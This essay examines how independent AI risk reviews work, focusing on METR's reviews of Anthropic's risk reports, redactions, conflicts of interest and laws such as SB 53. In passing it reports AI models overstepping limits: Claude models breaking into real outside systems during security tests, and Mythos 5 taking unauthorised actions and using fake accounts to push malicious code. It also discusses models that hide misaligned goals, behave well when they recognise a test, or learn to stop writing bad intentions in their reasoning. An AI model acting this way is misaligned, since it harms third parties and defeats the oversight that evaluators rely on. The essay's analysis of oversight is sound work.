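The evidence on social ties is much weaker. In another experiment by Moore and colleagues, some advisers never met their client, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about home towns and hobbies. These differences had no significant effect on the advisers' valuations. But a short chat with a stranger creates a much weaker tie than years in the same small community, where a harsh review could lose someone friends or a future job.

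In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold analysed 114 applications for fellowships from Sweden's Medical Research Council. Applicants with ties to a committee member scored about 0.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than equally productive applicants without them. The committee had barred members from scoring people they were connected to, so the higher scores came from those members' colleagues. Well-connected applicants may have been better in ways that publication counts don't measure, but the result is a reason to doubt that having one conflicted reviewer step aside is enough.

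Researchers know even less about the effect of a shared outlook. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, found that authors with financial conflicts were more likely to recommend a drug or device, but could not tell whether non-financial conflicts mattered. The increase in likelihood from financial conflicts was 26% across 21 studies, according to a summary of *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*. For clinical guidelines alone, however, the range of plausible values includes no effect (*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*).

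People's views can also affect which reviews they agree to do. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which side they would work for in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work only for the defence, and they were strongly opposed to the death penalty. None would work only for the prosecution, and 42 would take no death penalty cases.

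This selection had only a small effect on the experts available to each side. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, those willing to work for the prosecution averaged 3.3 and those willing to work for the defence averaged 3.2. The effect could be larger in AI, where people who consider a developer reckless may refuse to work with it. The remaining reviewers would then be more sympathetic to the developer, even if it chose among them at random.

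A developer or campaign group could use two reviewers who expect different answers and publish both reports. Choosing a single reviewer with the opposite outlook wouldn't guarantee a better review, as the Team B episode illustrates.

### What ordinary peer review catches

Scientific peer review is unreliable, even though it meets several of the conditions for independence. Authors usually don't pay or choose their reviewers, and journals try to avoid choosing the authors' close colleagues.

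In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate panels. Both panels accepted the same 22 papers and rejected the same 101, but they disagreed on the other 43. Each panel rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Panels that accepted the same number of papers at random would have disagreed on about 64, so the real panels disagreed only about a third less often. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the panels disagreed on 23% of them.

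Disagreement about which papers a conference should accept is partly a matter of taste, but missing a serious error is a clearer failure. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to about 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On average, reviewers found fewer than three of the nine errors in the first paper, and a short training course made little difference.

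If each reviewer has a 29% chance of spotting an error, at least one of three reviewers working independently would spot it 64% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because an error that one reviewer misses is often hard for the others to spot too. Peer reviewers also usually work from the finished paper, without the underlying data. A favourable review of an AI risk report is therefore weak evidence that the report has no serious faults, even if the reviewer was completely independent. It would help to know which tests the reviewer reran and which calculations they checked.

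### Independence or expertise?

People who know enough to find a subtle fault in an AI risk report often have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or have spent years warning about the danger. The case for using them anyway is that an outsider may not know which questions to ask. Someone who has never run a safety test, for example, might not think to check whether the model had seen the tasks in training. But experts may share the authors' blind spots, or notice a fault and decide it isn't worth mentioning.

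In 2017, the economist Danielle Li reported that reviewers of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health were better at judging the quality of work close to their own, but also biased in its favour. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with more impartial people could have led to worse decisions. However, a reviewer hired by an AI company to judge one report may be more biased, because the grant reviewers could compare many applications and had no client to please.

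Suppose an expert notices 70% of the serious faults in a report but mentions only half of those, while an outsider notices 40% and mentions them all. The outsider's review then reveals 40% of the faults, and the expert's reveals 35%. If the developer could not choose the expert or block the report, and the expert then mentioned 80% of what they noticed, the expert's review would reveal 56%. With these figures, changing the terms of the review helps more than replacing the expert with the outsider.

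The Gujarat trial partly avoided the choice between independence and expertise. The engineers who did the rechecks were experienced auditors, but their licences covered a different class of plant, so they weren't competing for the same clients. AI developers could look for reviewers in neighbouring fields such as computer security, biosecurity and nuclear safety. They could examine some parts of a risk report, though few would know how to tell whether a model was hiding its aims.

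A developer may sometimes have to accept a reviewer who has friends on its staff or shares its outlook. The evidence that these ties distort reviews is weaker than the evidence that reviews are distorted when the developer chooses the reviewer or controls publication. A contract can't remove these ties, but it can give the reviewer the right to publish and let an outside body decide disputes about what is confidential. The same body could draw reviewers by lot from a list that includes both people who expect high risk and people who expect low risk.

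## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

For most of 2026, Anthropic had the right to stop METR from publishing its reviews of the company's risk reports. METR published its first review in October 2025 and four more in 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's overall rating every time, but often thought the report didn't justify the rating. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR far more access and gave up the veto. Three weeks later, METR published an assessment from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

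### Three ratings for each claim

METR rates each main claim in a risk report on three criteria, which it first set out in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Adequacy of information covers whether the company explains its evidence clearly, without gaps it could easily fill. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the company is candid about the strength of its evidence. Agreement means whether METR believes the claim, given the report and anything else METR knows.

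The last rating lets METR accept a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. Suppose a reviewer starts 60% confident that a model's risk is very low. The company offers a reassuring staff survey, which the reviewer thinks is 1.2 times as likely if the risk is very low as if it isn't. The model has also been in public use for months without a serious incident, which the reviewer thinks is ten times as likely if the risk is very low. Together, these raise the odds from 1.5 to 18, a probability of 95%. Without the survey, the probability would have been 94%. The reviewer should agree with the company's conclusion and also say that the survey adds almost no support for it.

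These ratings are less independent than they look. METR calls a flaw "critical" only if it makes METR disagree with the report's key conclusion, so even a hopeless argument can't have a critical flaw if METR already believes its conclusion. In May 2026 METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers weren't good enough. METR could fix this by also grading whether the company's own evidence would be enough for someone who had no other information.

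### Five reviews in thirteen months

| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | Anthropic's control | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, written answers, interviews | Could check for secrets; changed nothing | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Veto; METR reworded one point | Agreed, but several supporting claims were weak |
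| May 2026 | The risk of Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | A private supplement and the survey questions | Veto; no redactions | Agreed, but the evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment risk from the July 2026 models is low | The private version of the August report | Veto; no redactions | Probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026 | The risk of the July models automating research is low | The private report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

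During the first review, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct one of its answers. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. (A model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down.) Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR also planned to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing staff who hadn't seen them, but had done only one such interview when it published its review.

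An earlier draft of that review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed its report. The fixes improved the report, but readers saw fewer faults than Anthropic would have published without help. In March and May 2026, METR therefore published two reviews each time, one of the original report and one of the version with Anthropic's corrections. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original report.

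Anthropic's corrections in March removed two significant and six minor issues, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR was still uncertain about one of the main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had also told METR privately that its experiments on secret side tasks had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to complete such tasks secretly, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

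The May review was harsher. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests and the model's public use had given no sign that the model could automate research. METR also corrected the staff survey miscount that it had repeated in March. But by May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

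In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", although it said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It raised its ratings for two of the four threats it assessed, but neither rating is above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's March review had criticised the evidence on misalignment, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the criticism contributed to the higher rating.

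Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then reviewed the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the private version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because training or safeguards had made them safe. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

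METR may not always be able to find reassurance outside Anthropic's reports. In March and May it relied partly on the model's harmless record in public use. But according to The Next Web, the August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company has no plans to release and that would therefore have no such record. In October METR relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and Anthropic is working to remove those limits.

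### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

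By METR's calculation from the private report, one of the company's main measures put the speed-up at 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", because Anthropic's revised threshold for automated research involves a doubling of the pace of progress. Both phrases are accurate, but "less than two" makes the threshold sound safely distant, whereas readers of "roughly two" would see that the company may already have reached it.

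In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. This is the closest METR has come to contradicting one of Anthropic's main findings. Anthropic's announcement to investors five days later doesn't settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold, because the announcement was based partly on future models.

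### The terms announced in October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like an employee's, and said Anthropic would do so whether or not the others did. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models.

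Anthropic announced the first arrangement on October 15. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff can use almost the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them computers and a place to work, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Under these terms, METR no longer depends entirely on the documents Anthropic chooses to send, and Anthropic can't suppress a verdict it dislikes. These were two of the weaknesses in the earlier reviews, although a veto of the March or May review would have been conspicuous because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was conducting them. Anthropic still chose its own reviewer, and it can still redact.

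### What Anthropic removed in November

METR tested how far redaction could go with a much larger study of the pace of Anthropic's research. The study took eleven weeks, from August to late October, and the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

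METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, but considered this estimate very uncertain.

The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely. However, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

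That reason has merit, since anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should not want every developer to learn how Anthropic doubled its pace. But the same information would be valuable to Anthropic's competitors, so the company would have wanted to remove it even if it posed no danger. Readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is much better than leaving readers to guess what was missing. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. More worryingly, it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers most need to see ambiguous evidence for themselves, because prior commitments can most easily influence how it is judged.

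METR did publish some of the evidence. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. A reader who distrusts METR's judgment can choose a different figure and say why, but outsiders can't do that with the redacted evidence.

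Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted the redactions but said the doubling had obviously been happening. A sceptic could just as easily have dismissed the finding. The redacted evidence might have given either of them reason to reconsider.

### Errors that came to light, and one that reviewers missed

Preparing for a review can expose mistakes before the reviewer sees anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts.

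Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that an earlier search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In March, METR had said that its confidence in the model's safety depended partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. That statement was still accurate, because the incident happened in a test before the model's public release. But the incident shows that a lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety if nobody has searched the records properly.

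From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were off for 133 million chats with contractors. The Next Web considered this the most serious problem in the August report. Anthropic discovered and disclosed the failure itself, and METR had no chance to catch it. METR had noted in its May review that it hadn't examined the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, but anyone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic could easily have assumed that METR had reviewed them.

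No METR review is publicly known to have changed an overall rating. The reviews did lead Anthropic to correct facts and wording, and may have made it more open about its doubts. In both sabotage reviews, METR warned that models might behave well because they recognised a test. The limitations listed in Anthropic's August report include a section titled "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

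Outsiders can't know what Anthropic would have written if it hadn't expected a review. In Gujarat, researchers could compare plants under the new audit system with similar plants under the old one, but METR's reviews have no such comparison group. The reviews also came too late to prevent anything, because Anthropic was already using all the models they covered.

### Too close, too small and there by permission

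Amodei compared the new evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check.

The main objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars.

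Gyges also traces links through Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The foundation funded the research centre from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that the foundation had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits there is no proof. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He also co-wrote the 2025 pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, the first that METR reviewed.

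Gyges's other objections are about size and power. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's staff also know that Anthropic can end their arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor.

Gyges considers the close ties the most serious problem and the lack of legal authority the least. Research on other kinds of reviewer suggests the reverse, because the evidence that reviews suffer is stronger when the organisation under review chooses the reviewer than when the two sides are friends. The objection about size is weaker, because a reviewer needn't check everything if the company can't predict what it will check. Engineers in Gujarat, for example, rechecked only a fifth of the readings. But METR would need the right to choose its own sample, and would still need enough people to understand what it found.

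METR depends on Anthropic for access, but it still wrote that the company's evidence was inadequate, published the survey mistake and disputed the finding on the research threshold. This shows that METR can publish unwelcome findings, but not whether it held back worse ones. It may also have an incentive to find danger, because an organisation that exists to assess dangerous AI matters more if the danger is real. METR has said that nobody should consider its early evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude to be audits.

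Ajeya Cotra of METR offers a different answer in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that no one has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She concludes that outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would have to trust METR not to lie about the facts, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions themselves.

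Cotra gives three reasons for publication. It helps good safety methods spread, because competing developers mostly learn about each other's methods from public documents. It also brings in scientists who could be harmed by a catastrophe but stand to gain less than company staff from faster progress. Finally, it lets other people judge the evaluators' work, which makes it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly evaluator.

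If METR published its evidence, its friendships and funding would matter less, because readers could spot a biased judgment more easily. But METR needs the developer's permission to publish that evidence, a requirement Gyges complains about. Cotra made the proposal in September, and by early November Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence from METR's largest study of the company. The study's conclusions still rest heavily on METR's own judgment.

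### What other developers allow

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a similar arrangement that METR tried with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence about whether AI agents could escape human control inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According to METR's announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

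Those terms were better than the ones for METR's separate reviews of Anthropic's reports that spring, which let Anthropic veto the whole document. METR also stated that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, which it could not say of its November study.

OpenAI has accepted other kinds of scrutiny. In 2025 it answered a checklist of METR's assumptions about GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra says a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. METR's other listed partners in trial assessments include Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but no Chinese developer.

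Government bodies can also publish a second opinion. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In October Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report by the institute.

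Both testers found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A single joint report might have hidden this disagreement, which matters a great deal for how far to trust the newer models.

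### What the law requires

Most outside review of these reports is voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to involve any. They can remove trade secrets from these documents, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

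In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. Mowshowitz also discusses a leaked draft, written by Anthropic, of a federal bill that would have overridden much state law. Companies' lobbying therefore affects which outsiders may examine them and what those outsiders may publish.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice also agree to use qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models. They don't have to if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find anyone suitable.

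The second exception could matter, because few organisations have the necessary skills. METR already gives the AI Office technical help and also reviews the companies that the office regulates. Even a strict legal duty to hire an outside reviewer would do little good if every developer had to choose from the same few candidates.

### Who reviews the campaigners?

No law or contract gives outside reviewers staff-like access to MIRI or the AI Futures Project. Such access matters less there, since both groups' arguments rest mostly on public evidence that any critic can examine. But critics choose which claims to attack, and the groups can ignore them. Some warnings also rest on private evidence, such as Coxon's account of what AI executives admit in private. A reviewer with staff-like access to the executives' company could at least ask them about it.

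The 12 reviews of Carlsmith's report that Open Philanthropy published are the closest equivalent to METR's reviews. But Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers and employed Carlsmith, so it had similar control over the process to what Anthropic had over METR's reviews.

METR's three ratings would work just as well for assessing a warning. A reviewer could ask whether MIRI's *The Problem* explains its evidence clearly, whether its argument shows that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would be a catastrophe, and whether the reviewer believes that it would. Someone might consider the danger serious for other reasons and still find MIRI's argument inadequate, as METR did with Anthropic's reassurances in May. MIRI's donors are unlikely to tell it that its argument is inadequate, because they mostly accept its conclusion, and MIRI has an easy excuse to ignore critics who reject that conclusion.
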